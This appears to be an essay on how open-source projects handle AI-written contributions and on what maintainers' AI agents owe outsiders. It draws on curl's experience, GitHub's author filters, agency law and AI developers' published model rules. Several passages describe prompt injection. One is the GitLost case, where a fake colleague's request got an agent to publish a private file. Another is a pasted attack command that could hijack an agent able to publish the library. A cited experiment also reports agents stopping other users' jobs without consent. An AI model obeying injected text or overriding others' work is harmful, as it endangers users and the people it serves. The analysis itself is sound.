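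AI tools do much of the work of writing a change but much less of the work of reviewing it. A maintainer still has to work out the change's purpose, check that it works, decide whether it suits the project and maintain it for years. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) points out that volunteers often do this work, and some of them now enjoy it less. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who used to like reviewing beginners' mistakes because they came from a real attempt to learn. The mentor now feels that reviewers "are doing free work for robots to validate their code". "Slop" is maintainers' word for careless AI output, and a DDoS is an attack that swamps a server with requests.

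### When a good patch isn't worth reading

Maintainers have coding agents too. Robles and German argue in their essay on stewardship communities that a maintainer who understands a problem can often have an agent fix it with less effort than she would need to evaluate a stranger's fix. Reviewing even good code from outside may then be a poor use of her time.

Suppose the calendar library's owner already knows about the clock fault when a stranger sends a repair. Let c be the hours she needs to review it, d the hours she would need to make her own repair, and p the chance that the stranger's is good enough to use. Let q be the chance that reviewing it turns the stranger into a regular contributor, and W the hours of work that such a contributor would save her. The review is worth her time if

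pd + qW > c.

If, to use invented numbers, a maintainer needs one hour to review a stranger's patch and four hours to write her own, and half of strangers' patches are usable, each review saves her two hours of work on average. That is more than the hour she spends reviewing, even if the stranger never returns. If an AI agent cuts the time she needs for her own patch to half an hour, the stranger's patch saves her only 15 minutes on average, and the chance that the stranger stays has to make up the other 45. If a regular contributor would save her 50 hours, a 1.5% chance is enough.

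That is a low bar, so a maintainer who refuses all outside code must either expect very few strangers to stay or have no time left to invest in them. Both are plausible. Someone with five free hours a week can't review forty patches, however promising the contributors are. It has also become harder to guess who will stay, because AI can write the patch, the explanation and the replies to a reviewer's questions. The developers of the Zig programming language ban AI contributions largely for this reason. They see reviewing a first pull request as an investment in a future colleague, and believe it is wasted when a language model has done the work.

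A bug report keeps its value in this calculation, because the owner can't ask an agent to fix a fault she doesn't know about.

### Was there a flood in 2025?

Afroz and colleagues collected 1,224,374 pull requests and 822,133 issues from 294 popular repositories, covering 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for the first two years, projected it into 2025 as a baseline, and compared the projection with what happened. One-time contributors are people who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue:

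| Who sent the pull requests | Number, against the baseline | Extra per week | Share merged, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.80% | 520 | −1.06% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% | 25 | −18.18% |
| Everyone else | +6.91% | 497 | −3.45% |

The 18.18% fall is relative. The merge rate for one-time contributors was about nine percentage points below the baseline, which implies that maintainers merged roughly 41% of these pull requests, compared with the 50% or so that the model predicted.

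The drop could come from worse submissions or from less patient maintainers. If maintainers started closing anything that looked machine-made, the merge rate would fall even if newcomers' code was as good as before. Probably both happened, but Afroz and colleagues couldn't see who had used AI, and merge rates alone can't separate the two explanations. The estimated sizes of the drops are also rough. The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate for either group, even though the two groups together include everyone, possibly because the researchers modelled each row separately.

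The extra pull requests came overwhelmingly from people who had contributed more than once. One-time contributors sent about 25 more a week across all 294 repositories, or one more per repository every twelve weeks. Pull requests to Kibana, Elastic's data-display tool, rose from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, and Elastic's own staff presumably wrote many of them. However, a newcomer who sends five careless patches counts as a repeat contributor, and the data stops before 2026, when agents became much more capable.

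The results for issues are weaker still. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024, when there should have been no effect. Pull requests showed none, but issues showed significant "effects", so issues were already changing before 2025. The number of issues in 2025 was 8.12% below the baseline, though it rose sharply towards the end of the year. The researchers suspect that agents that search code for bugs had begun filing reports.

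### curl's flood of accurate reports

curl shows what happened next in one heavily used project. For six years it ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities. It ended the programme in January 2026, after AI-written reports had pushed the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the false reports have been "practically gone" since the spring. In the months before October, curl received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all written with some help from AI. Most were accurate, though far too long. People often advise Stenberg to ignore such reports, but he answers that a real flaw endangers curl's users no matter who or what found it.

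This weakens the usual argument for gates, that they keep out bad reports. A perfect detector of false reports would hardly have reduced curl's work in the autumn of 2026. But it strengthens the argument that gates save maintainers time, because maintainers have to act on good reports and can't just discard them as they would bad ones.

curl's most drastic gate was a month of silence. Its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes this as "possibly our best project decision in a long while". They had feared an avalanche when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven reports in the first week, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity. The pause seems to have done little harm, though that was partly luck. Cline was less lucky when it left Khan's warnings unanswered.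 At least curl announced its silence in advance, so nobody who wrote in July had to wonder why no answer came.

The relief ended in October, when about ten reports arrived each day for several days in a row. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes every key maintainer as strained and overloaded, and announces that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues. Over 90% of recent reports had fallen below the "high" level. Because attackers can also read public issues, they get a little longer to exploit each flaw. The maintainers accepted this in the hope that more people would share the work.

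Stenberg (2026) reports in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, already a record. Only fourteen people had made ten or more commits, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thinks the public reports gave people who wanted to help somewhere to start. In *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) also credits AI with giving many of the first-time authors the help and confidence they needed.

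The tools that overloaded curl's maintainers also brought them new colleagues. This is one unusually famous project, and Stenberg now spends more time on review. But curl was under as much pressure as almost any project, and it got through the autumn by letting more people in.

### Gates on who may send code

Other projects have restricted who can send code. The table compares three of them with curl:

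| Project | Who may send code | What other people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostty, a terminal program | Anyone a maintainer has vouched for | Open issues, join discussions, ask for a vouch |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | People with an invitation | Send reports, analysis and context |
| Ladybird, a web browser | The maintainers | Report bugs, test, discuss technical questions |
| curl | Anyone, with at most two pull requests open at once | Everything |

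A newcomer to Ghostty needs a maintainer to vouch for her only once, and can then send as many pull requests as she likes. Ghostty also keeps a public list of people it has "denounced" for bad AI contributions. They can't contribute to Ghostty, and other projects may use the list too. This could save other maintainers some trouble, but it also means that one maintainer's mistake can get a person blocked from projects where no one has seen her work. Vouching also depends on the maintainer's judgement, which can be wrong, as the maintainer of xz would surely have vouched for Jia Tan.

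Codex used to accept outside code but now requires an invitation, and its published rules are unclear about whether an invitation covers one change or all later ones. Ladybird has the simplest gate, since it takes no public pull requests. Its maintainers write the code with a good deal of help from agents.

curl's limit of two applies to everyone, with or without AI. Stenberg (2026) explains in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that the maintainers would rather get each change right before its author sends more. Of the four gates, this one costs an honest newcomer least, since hardly anybody's first contribution comes in threes.

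In February 2026, GitHub gave every repository a setting that turns off pull requests or restricts them to collaborators. It later let maintainers limit how many pull requests a person without write access can send, with exceptions for people they trust. GitHub cited the growth in AI-assisted pull requests as a reason.

### How common are these rules?

Closed projects are unusual. Hora and colleagues looked for rules about AI in the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found them in 245, or about 12%. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations and read all 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually has conditions, with 67.3% of the policies requiring close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code, and 48.8% requiring contributors to disclose AI use.

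The researchers also recorded 188 measures against slop. Closing pull requests accounts for 48.4% of them and banning users for 20.8%. Banning therefore makes up about 39 of the measures, so at most 14% of the policies include it.

Robles and German studied the policies of 209 projects, 42 of which prohibit AI. They chose the projects for the variety of their views, so this count doesn't show how common prohibition is. In explaining their bans, 34 of the 42 projects mention the burden on maintainers, 33 mention code quality and 24 mention copyright. Only 17 of the 209 projects explicitly treat newcomers differently from regulars, and some do so for the newcomers' benefit. LLVM, for instance, bars people from using AI on issues it labels as good first tasks, so that beginners still have issues to learn from.

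Several projects are stricter about reports than about code. NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, accepts AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but doesn't accept AI-written issue descriptions. Robles and German explain that maintainers can test code, whereas an invented bug looks like a real one until somebody has spent time trying to reproduce it. The stricter rule is reasonable but hard on people like the dentist. If she described the clock fault in Portuguese and had a language model translate it into English, a strict maintainer might reject a true report because of how she translated it.

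### Which gates do maintainers prefer?

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how projects were coping, drew up a list of 11 responses, and asked 229 people in open source how likely they were to adopt each one. The researchers also rated the effort each would take:

| Response | Likely or very likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and security checks | 73% | Low |
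| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | 71% | Low |
| Making contributors show that they understand their change | 67% | Medium |
| Requiring people to disclose AI use | 63% | Low |
| Asking about plans or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fitting AI rules to the project's purpose | 60% | Medium |
| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age | 58% | Medium |
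| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judging the contributor's plan before the code, or instead of it | 43% | High |
| Verified identity or endorsement by trusted members | 39% | High |
| Sharing the sorting work among more people | 34% | High |

A newcomer whose work is good can pass automated checks of her code on her first day, but she may still fail checks on her identity or endorsements. The 39% support for checking identities may reflect only the effort involved, rather than a belief among maintainers that it is fairer to judge the work. Every low-effort response got at least 63% support, and every high-effort one got less than 50%.

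GitHub's filter for agents screens messages by who wrote them, and there is a good reason for this. A maintainer can run a patch to see what it does, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a message will hijack an agent.

It is more worrying that closing submissions without review is popular. Warning signs such as a very large change or a missing approval catch careless AI work, but beginners also send changes that are too large and don't know whom to ask for approval. Afroz and colleagues call the danger a "rigidity trap", in which a project protects its reviewers with barriers that take little effort, looks stable for a few years, and then has no new reviewers to replace them.

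### What makes a newcomer's AI-written change worth reviewing?

Most of the 239 reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed would give a newcomer a chance to have her pull request reviewed, even if they suspected that she had an AI write it and wouldn't come back. In the survey, 55.6% said they want her to show that she understands the change before they review it, and 38.1% want her to discuss the issue first. Only 12.6% would close the pull request because it looked like unedited AI output.

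Rahman and colleagues also asked how much ten signals affect a newcomer's credibility. These are the shares who rated a signal as highly or extremely influential:

| Signal | Share of reviewers |
|---|---|
| Responds professionally to first feedback | 82.4% |
| Gives evidence of testing beyond "it works for me" | 81.2% |
| Keeps the change to a sensible size | 77.8% |
| Responds when automated checks fail | 71.5% |
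| Has an active GitHub profile | 23.4% |
| Says she intends to keep contributing | 21.3% |

A newcomer with no history in the project can do everything in the first four rows. But a gate that blocks her before any conversation starts also keeps maintainers from seeing the signal they value most.

Reviewers were describing what they would do, and they may be less kind in practice. Their other answers suggest that contributors do lose some goodwill by using AI. When automated checks had passed, 52.3% would accept a person's reorganisation of existing code without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI-written one. The true gap is probably smaller, because the question about AI always came second and was worded a little differently. Some reviewers also wrote that they had given up on teaching and now send a short checklist instead of explaining their reasoning.

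Good answers to a reviewer's questions are also getting easier to fake. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking newcomers why a change is needed and which alternatives they tried, because real knowledge of a project is harder to fake than a patch. They leave open how quickly agents will learn to pass such tests, but an agent that can write the patch can probably already explain it reasonably well.

### When the newcomer is an agent

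Some would-be contributors are unsupervised AI agents. Hora and colleagues recorded about 26 bans on such agents, 13.8% of all the measures they recorded, so at most one policy in eleven contains one. Several of the bans name the personal assistant OpenClaw, whose own maintainers welcome AI-written pull requests and ask only that people disclose them.

A ban is hard to enforce. One maintainer whom Afroz and colleagues interviewed considers language models "very poor at detecting other LLMs". The project behind Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, judges accounts by their behaviour and permanently bans any that sends pull requests in bulk like a bot, even if a human owns it. Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript, has a gentler rule. Its maintainers label a suspicious submission "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person replies, so an honest newcomer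 can keep hers open with one comment if she sees the label in time.

Other maintainers write instructions for the agents themselves. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, use their contribution guide to order unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. They do this openly and for a good reason, but it works the same way as a prompt injection, so an agent that reliably ignored strangers' instructions would ignore theirs too. The maintainers of DSPy, a toolkit for building programs on language models, ask agents to have their users submit the contribution, which at least leaves the decision with the user.

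The fact that an agent sent a report is weak evidence of whether anyone needs it. Stenberg finds it strange to receive AI-found bug reports about problems that have never hurt anybody. But if the dentist told her own assistant to report the clock fault, the agent would be reporting a problem that had moved her appointments.

### Who will maintain the project next?

An open-source licence lets the dentist copy the calendar library, repair the clock fault and share her version, but it gives her no right to take part in the project or have a maintainer look at her repair. Robles and German make this point at the start of their essay, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Ladybird has broken a promise. Still, the right to copy is less useful than it sounds, because her version would help only the people who switched to it, and everybody else's appointments would keep moving.

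Robles and German are more concerned about what gating does to the projects themselves. In what they call a "stewardship community", a small core decides who may write code while everyone else contributes reports and discussion. With good agents, the core can produce at least as much as before, and the project looks healthy from outside. But only two or three people, or even one, may know how it works, and the old way of training their successors is gone. It may be too late to start looking for successors by the time they leave.

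Gates may also narrow the range of people who succeed current maintainers. People tend to form ties with others like themselves (homophily), so maintainers may invite people who resemble them. Insiders always decided who got write access, but a stranger could first show them her code. With invitations or vouching, they choose before they have seen it.

This argument rests on five examples, and no one has followed a gated project long enough to test it. Ghostty's gate may turn out to be harmless, since a newcomer can ask for a vouch and then work her way up as before. Robles and German want maintainers to train successors deliberately, as a land trust prepares people to look after the land. They don't want projects to reopen completely, because the burden of review would return.

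A more immediate effect is on whose problems get solved. A user with an unusual need could once improve her chances by writing the code herself. At Codex or Ladybird she can only describe the need and hope that insiders and their agents work on it. Symfony Language Tools, which has turned off pull requests, already uses agents to write code for well-understood issues. If a project like that put its agents behind GitHub's default filter, the dentist could neither send a fix nor have the agents read her report.

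## What does an agent owe people it does not work for?

If the calendar library's agents never read the dentist's report, she has lost something, but it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her, since nobody hired the agents to help her. Many people who write to companies and newspapers get no answer, and few of them think they were owed one.

An outsider who complains about an agent could mean that it didn't do what she asked, that nobody considered what she wrote before deciding what to do, or that the agent harmed her. These are separate claims. A judge hears a defendant without obeying him, and a driver avoids hitting pedestrians without consulting them. But language models can't reliably consider what they read without obeying it, so a model that reads a stranger's message may follow any instructions in it.

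Nearly everyone agrees that an agent doesn't have to obey outsiders and shouldn't harm them, though people disagree about what counts as harm. Most of the argument about filters is over whether the agent owes outsiders a hearing, and the answer depends on whom the agent is meant to serve.

### Loyalty within the law

On the simplest view, an agent does whatever its principals want within the law and owes everyone else only what the law requires. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law published by the American Law Institute, sets out a version of this view for human agents. Under section 8.01, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. A comment on section 1.04 treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. The Restatement therefore applies to software only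 by analogy, and any legal duties in the calendar project fall on the people who run the agent.

A good practical argument for strict loyalty is that a maintainer who gives an agent access to her code has to know that a stranger with a moving story can't redirect the agent. If the agent weighed everybody's needs, anyone could redirect it by inventing a convincing one. In the GitLost test, for instance, a request that seemed to come from a colleague in sales was enough to get the agent to publish a private file.

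A loyal agent still has a reason to listen to strangers. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. A human assistant who threw away every letter from a stranger would fail in this duty if one of those letters reported a fault that the principal would want to fix.

The maintainers can release the agent from the duty by telling it that they don't want strangers' messages. Choosing a filter setting might count as telling it, but GitHub's default applies to maintainers who have never thought about the question, so it is poor evidence that they don't want to hear about the clock fault.

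Strict loyalty does less for people whose problems the maintainers don't care about. Under strict loyalty, the agent owes it to the maintainers to pass on facts, so it listens to an outsider only if she is useful to them. The dentist probably is, but a blind user who asks for three months of work on screen readers may not be, however good his reasons.

### Duties that a principal can't cancel

A second view keeps the agent loyal to its principals but adds duties to everyone that the principals can't cancel. The law already imposes some duties of this kind. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or negligence) is liable to the person harmed, even when acting for someone else. Under section 7.02, this applies only if the agent owed that particular person a duty. The dentist would struggle to show such a duty, because the maintainers promised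 her nothing, open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, and the law rarely requires people to read messages sent to them.

Moral duties may go further. In *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975), the philosopher and lawyer Richard Wasserstrom argued that lawyers come to live in a simplified moral world, in which they ignore things that would matter to anyone else. He gave the example of a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. On the usual view, her lawyer should set aside any moral objection and write the will. Wasserstrom accepted that roles can change what people ought to do, as when parents put their own child first. He also thought criminal defense lawyers had a special case for single-minded loyalty to their clients, but he was much more doubtful about such loyalty in other legal work.

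A year later, in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), Charles Fried defended lawyers' loyalty to their clients by comparing a lawyer to a friend, who may put one person's interests first even when a stranger needs help more. His argument is more persuasive in a courtroom, where the other side also has a lawyer and a judge is watching, than in a repository, where the dentist has neither.

*Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a 1962 Minnesota case, is an extreme example of such loyalty. A young man sued after a car crash, and a doctor working for the defence found a life-threatening bulge in his aorta that his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers did not tell him and settled for $6,500. He learned of the danger about two years later from another examination. The state's supreme court let him reopen the settlement because he had been a minor at the time and the lawyers had not told the judge who approved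 it about the bulge. But the court accepted that the lawyers may have had no duty to tell the young man himself. The American Bar Association's model rules now allow lawyers to reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but still don't require them to.

The defence lawyers knew about the danger, whereas maintainers who filter out strangers may never learn of one. They can't conceal a report they haven't seen, but deliberately avoiding such knowledge is almost as bad as having it and keeping quiet, at least when they could have guessed what kind of thing strangers would report.

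The professional code of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, is stricter with the people it covers than the bar's rules are with lawyers. Under the code, AI professionals must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and they may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. The code also includes a warning that careless reports can cause harm.

All this protects outsiders quite well against an agent that lies to them or damages their property. It gives less support to their claim to be heard, because failing to read a message is usually a failure to help rather than a harm. An agent has a duty to listen only where the danger is serious and listening takes little effort. The dentist's messages about moving appointments might not meet those conditions.

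### A say for everyone affected

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asks how a democracy should decide who gets a vote. It can't settle this by voting, because it would first have to decide who could take part. One answer is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects.

Who is affected depends on what the group decides. If the calendar library's maintainers drop support for summer time, they affect dentists in Lisbon, but leaving the code alone may affect nobody. So the maintainers can't first list the affected people and then let those people decide. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical, Goodin also considers limiting what a group may do to outsiders, or making the group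 compensate them.

Under this view, the dentist has a claim whether or not she has ever written code, because her appointments move either way. But the view is hard to apply, because a popular library may have millions of indirect users, most of whom have never heard of it. They can also switch to another calendar app more easily than they can leave a country, so the maintainers have less power over them than a government would. And people can have a say without writing to an agent, for example through a survey or a representative.

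Goodin's alternatives are more practical here. If a project won't let its agent hear outsiders, it can limit what the agent does to them. Ignoring the dentist does her no harm if the agent only checks spelling in the documentation. If the agent decides which faults to fix first, it affects her much more, so it has more need to know what she wrote.

GitHub's advice on lockdown mode, its older author filter, partly follows this pattern. GitHub lets maintainers switch the filter off for sorting issues, but also for uses such as planning work from issues and publishing reports about all the activity in a repository. An agent would do any of these jobs badly if it read only what insiders wrote.

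### If the project belongs to its users

Some people would go further and say that a public project's agent works for the public. Many projects ask strangers to test their software and report faults, and some take donations or belong to charitable foundations. An agent that sorts issues for such a project is more like a clerk in a public office than a private secretary. On this view, the dentist may be one of its principals, and she doesn't have to show that she is useful or in danger.

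The obvious reply is that maintainers are often unpaid and never agreed, in a licence or elsewhere, to serve everyone who uses their work. The Restatement also defines agency partly by the principal's control over the agent, and a community has no agreed membership and no way to give a single instruction.

Making outsiders principals would also be dangerous. An agent is supposed to follow its principals' instructions, so if every user were a principal, an attacker could open a hostile issue and claim it was a legitimate order.

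A better version comes from the law of trusts, where a trustee has to act for the benefit of certain people without taking orders from them. If maintainers hold their authority partly for the library's users, they can keep sole control of the agent but still have to find out what those users need. The dentist would then have a claim to be heard but no power to give orders. This version fits a foundation that looks after widely used software much better than a programmer who put a weekend project online. The calendar library could be either kind of project, and its maintainers' duties would depend on which it is.

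### One agent each, or one for everybody?

A defender of strict loyalty might say the dentist should get her own agent. If everyone had one, the agents could negotiate with each other, and none would have to look after strangers.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something close to this in 77 scenarios where several people wanted different things from one shared resource. In these scenarios, researchers split a budget for running AI jobs, developers tried to merge fixes before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered food or booked travel. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

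The coordinator did better in all four settings. These are the results for one of the five models they tested, Claude Opus 5, in the three settings with directly comparable figures:

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Release | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
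| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

For group orders, the researchers checked whether the final order respected one person's request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness explains only some of this. In the research setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's agents that took any action fell from 66% with four users to 10% with sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent around four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good total could hide a loss to someone whose job another agent had stopped.

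The group orders are the most useful part for the question of hearing. In almost every run, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order before it did so. But the agent had the message in view only about half to two thirds of the time, and when it didn't, it was much less likely to respect the request. The researchers then reran the failed cases with different rules:

| Rule in the rerun | Request respected, Opus 5 | Request respected, Sonnet 5 |
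|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all its messages first | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Putting one agent in charge made almost no difference, but making the agent read its messages helped a great deal. The person making the request didn't need authority over the agent that placed the order.

But being heard wasn't always enough. At the clinic, callers sometimes gave information about a patient over several separate calls. When Opus 5's team failed to book one of these patients properly, at least one agent had all the facts about the urgency in 80% of cases. The team also did better at the clinic when its agents couldn't message each other, perhaps because they could still read shared notes about each patient.

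Separate agents can work well with better instructions. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day bookings, act on what other callers told them and book before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95%. That beat the coordinator, which had not received those instructions.

The experiments included no attackers, so they measure what an agent gains by reading other people's messages but not the risk. Every user in them also had an agent that could take part. If the dentist sent an agent to the calendar library, GitHub's filter would rank its message at the bottom whether it posted under her account or its own.

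### Is a filter by role a form of prejudice?

Even if the maintainers would lose nothing by ignoring the dentist, she might feel insulted. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named this kind of insult "testimonial injustice" in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A person suffers it when someone gives her word less credit than it deserves because of a prejudice about her social identity. One of Fricker's main examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man who tells the truth to a white jury that won't believe him. For Fricker, the jury wrongs him as someone capable of knowing things, on top of any practical harm. Prejudice can also keep anyone from asking for a person's testimony in the first place.

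That earlier kind looks a lot like a filter, since the dentist tells the truth and the agent never receives it. But being an outsider to a software project isn't a social identity in the way that race or class is. Fricker also holds that someone who makes a reasonable mistake commits no injustice, unlike a prejudiced person, who holds on to a judgement against the evidence for some bad motive.

A sender's role is evidence of how trustworthy a message is. Maintainers of the Java projects rejected strangers' security reports more often than other people's, and anyone with write access has little need to hijack an agent. So a maintainer who trusts strangers' messages less isn't necessarily prejudiced against them.

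Still, two things make the comparison with Fricker's cases harder to dismiss. First, GitHub's filter is unresponsive to evidence by design, since no number of accurate reports would raise the dentist's level. We would suspect a person of prejudice if he still disbelieved a neighbour after fifty true reports. The filter has no motives, but the people who keep using it can see the dentist's record. Second, the filter would reproduce any prejudice in maintainers' earlier decisions about roles, even if nobody intended it to.

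GitHub presents lockdown mode as protection from "untrusted users" that leaves only "legitimate contributor content". "Untrusted" can simply mean that nobody has checked, but "legitimate" suggests that something is wrong with everyone else's messages. The filter checks only whether the author has write access, so a message from someone without it doesn't count as legitimate contributor content, even if the project merged that person's fix last week. "Content from people with write access" would be more accurate.

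I don't think "testimonial injustice" is quite the right name for what happens to the dentist, because the filter doesn't measure whether a message is believable. Maintainers might trust her report completely and still want to keep its text away from an agent with dangerous powers, just as a hospital can turn visitors away during an outbreak without doubting their honesty. But a decent hospital would still let those visitors telephone, and the dentist has more reason to complain if the project gives her no other way to reach anyone.

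### Judging one person by the average

Filtering by role also raises an older worry about judging individuals by statistics. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, 501 of whom hadn't paid. The organiser picks a spectator and sues him for the price of a ticket. He probably didn't pay, but none of the evidence is about him in particular, and most people think a court shouldn't make him pay on the statistics alone.

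The dentist has a much stronger case on the numbers. In the earlier example of a year's messages to the calendar library, only ten of 1,000 were hostile, so a randomly chosen stranger is almost certainly honest. Excluding all strangers makes sense only if one attack would do more harm than 99 honest messages would do good. That could easily be true if the agent can publish new versions of the library, but it probably isn't if the agent can only attach labels.

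The usual defence of these filters is that the agent can't reliably tell honest strangers from hostile ones. Airports search everybody for a similar reason, and few passengers take it as an accusation. The dentist also loses less than Cohen's spectator, who would have to pay for something he may not have done.

This is a fair defence of the agent but a less convincing one of the maintainers, who chose what the filter checks and can read the dentist's report without any risk of prompt injection. They can tell people apart, though it takes time. The filter also differs from an airport search, after which honest passengers can board, because it keeps the dentist blocked until a maintainer intervenes.

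### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people, and these rules deal mostly with whose instructions count. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users.

In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions from anyone who isn't one of its principals, including those in an email or a search result, as information, not orders. Claude should still care about these people's wellbeing. If it negotiates for somebody, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. These duties limit Claude's loyalty to its principals, much as Wasserstrom might have wanted.

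AAAI gives human professionals one duty that Anthropic does not yet give Claude. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to essentially rule out reporting its principals' misconduct to outsiders without permission, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet. If Claude learned that the calendar library's maintainers were hiding a dangerous flaw, it could object or refuse to help hide the flaw, but it shouldn't warn the library's users on its own initiative.

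OpenAI has made a similar distinction since the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an early commentary, quotes a rule that models must treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists malicious instructions hidden in a website as one way a third party might mislead a model.

The latest revision, which OpenAI announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values, including harm minimisation and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect. The dentist is plainly one of those people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models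 "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects down to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also relays an AI model's assessment that it makes little difference in practice. Side effects often fall on third parties, who get little protection from a duty that the user can cancel. OpenAI keeps some limits that nobody can override, so the change matters mainly for lesser harms.

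Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code ranks first, followed by the policies of the organisations that deploy the models, and then users' preferences. Web pages, files, tool outputs and other AI systems have no authority by default. A model should fail at its task if succeeding would seriously violate the code. Microsoft isn't using the draft in training yet and plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

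"No authority" describes the dentist's position better than "hostile by default", the phrase in Microsoft's security advice about public issues, because a message without authority can still be worth reading.

None of the three companies lets outsiders give its models orders, but Anthropic and OpenAI do want their models to consider outsiders' interests. A model can't be considerate towards someone whose message it never receives, so whoever sets the filter has to decide whether the dentist's message reaches the model.

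### A first-time user finds a security flaw

Suppose a school secretary opens a meeting invitation with an odd repeat pattern, and her calendar app starts a program she has never seen. The fault is in the calendar library, so she finds its repository, creates an account and opens a public issue. She doesn't know that projects often have a private address for reporting security flaws. To be helpful, she pastes in the full text of the invitation, including the attacker's command.

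The maintainers' agent could mark her issue as urgent, but it is on GitHub's default setting and never receives it. The four views agree that somebody should probably read her report, but they give different reasons and leave the maintainers different amounts of freedom:

| View | Why somebody should hear her | May the maintainers decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty within the law | They would want to know about the flaw | Yes, unless a law requires them to act |
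| Loyalty with duties to everyone | Other people are in danger, and reading one issue is cheap | Only if listening would be too costly or dangerous |
| A say for all affected | She and the library's other users have a stake in the repair | Only if others have more at stake |
| A project held for its users | The maintainers' authority exists partly to protect people like her | Not just because they would rather not know |

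The differences matter most when the maintainers are tired and decide to ignore strangers for a while. Under strict loyalty, they may do so, even if it is unwise. If they have duties to everyone, they should at least keep a private address open and have a person read what arrives. Cline had such an address, but it didn't help while Khan's report sat unanswered. A foundation that holds widely used software for the public should probably do more, such as finding someone to cover while the regular maintainers rest.

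None of this means the agent should read her issue. The command she pasted might hijack the agent, though she meant no harm. If the agent can reach the credentials for publishing the library, the attacker could then send a malicious version to everyone whose calendar app uses the library. Those people don't work for the project either. Most have never written to it, and they can't object when a maintainer lowers the filter for the secretary's sake.

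Anyone who believes in duties to third parties has to count these people too, and their claim may be stronger than the secretary's. If the agent is hijacked, the project's own tool does the damage, whereas leaving the secretary's issue unread looks more like a failure to help, and many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. That distinction is less clear than usual here, because the maintainers also distribute the flawed library.

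The two groups are also largely the same people. Anyone whose calendar app uses the library is at risk from the flaw while the report goes unread, but also if an agent that can publish software reads the report and is hijacked. They would presumably want the project to keep the secretary's text away from any agent that can publish software and to have someone else read it promptly.

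## How can an agent hear strangers without being steered by them?

When someone phones to report a fire, the operator sends an engine to the address the caller gives. The caller supplies the facts but has no authority over the engine, since the fire service has already decided how its operators should respond to a reported fire. If the caller also told the operator to hand over the keys to the station, she would ignore that and still send the engine.

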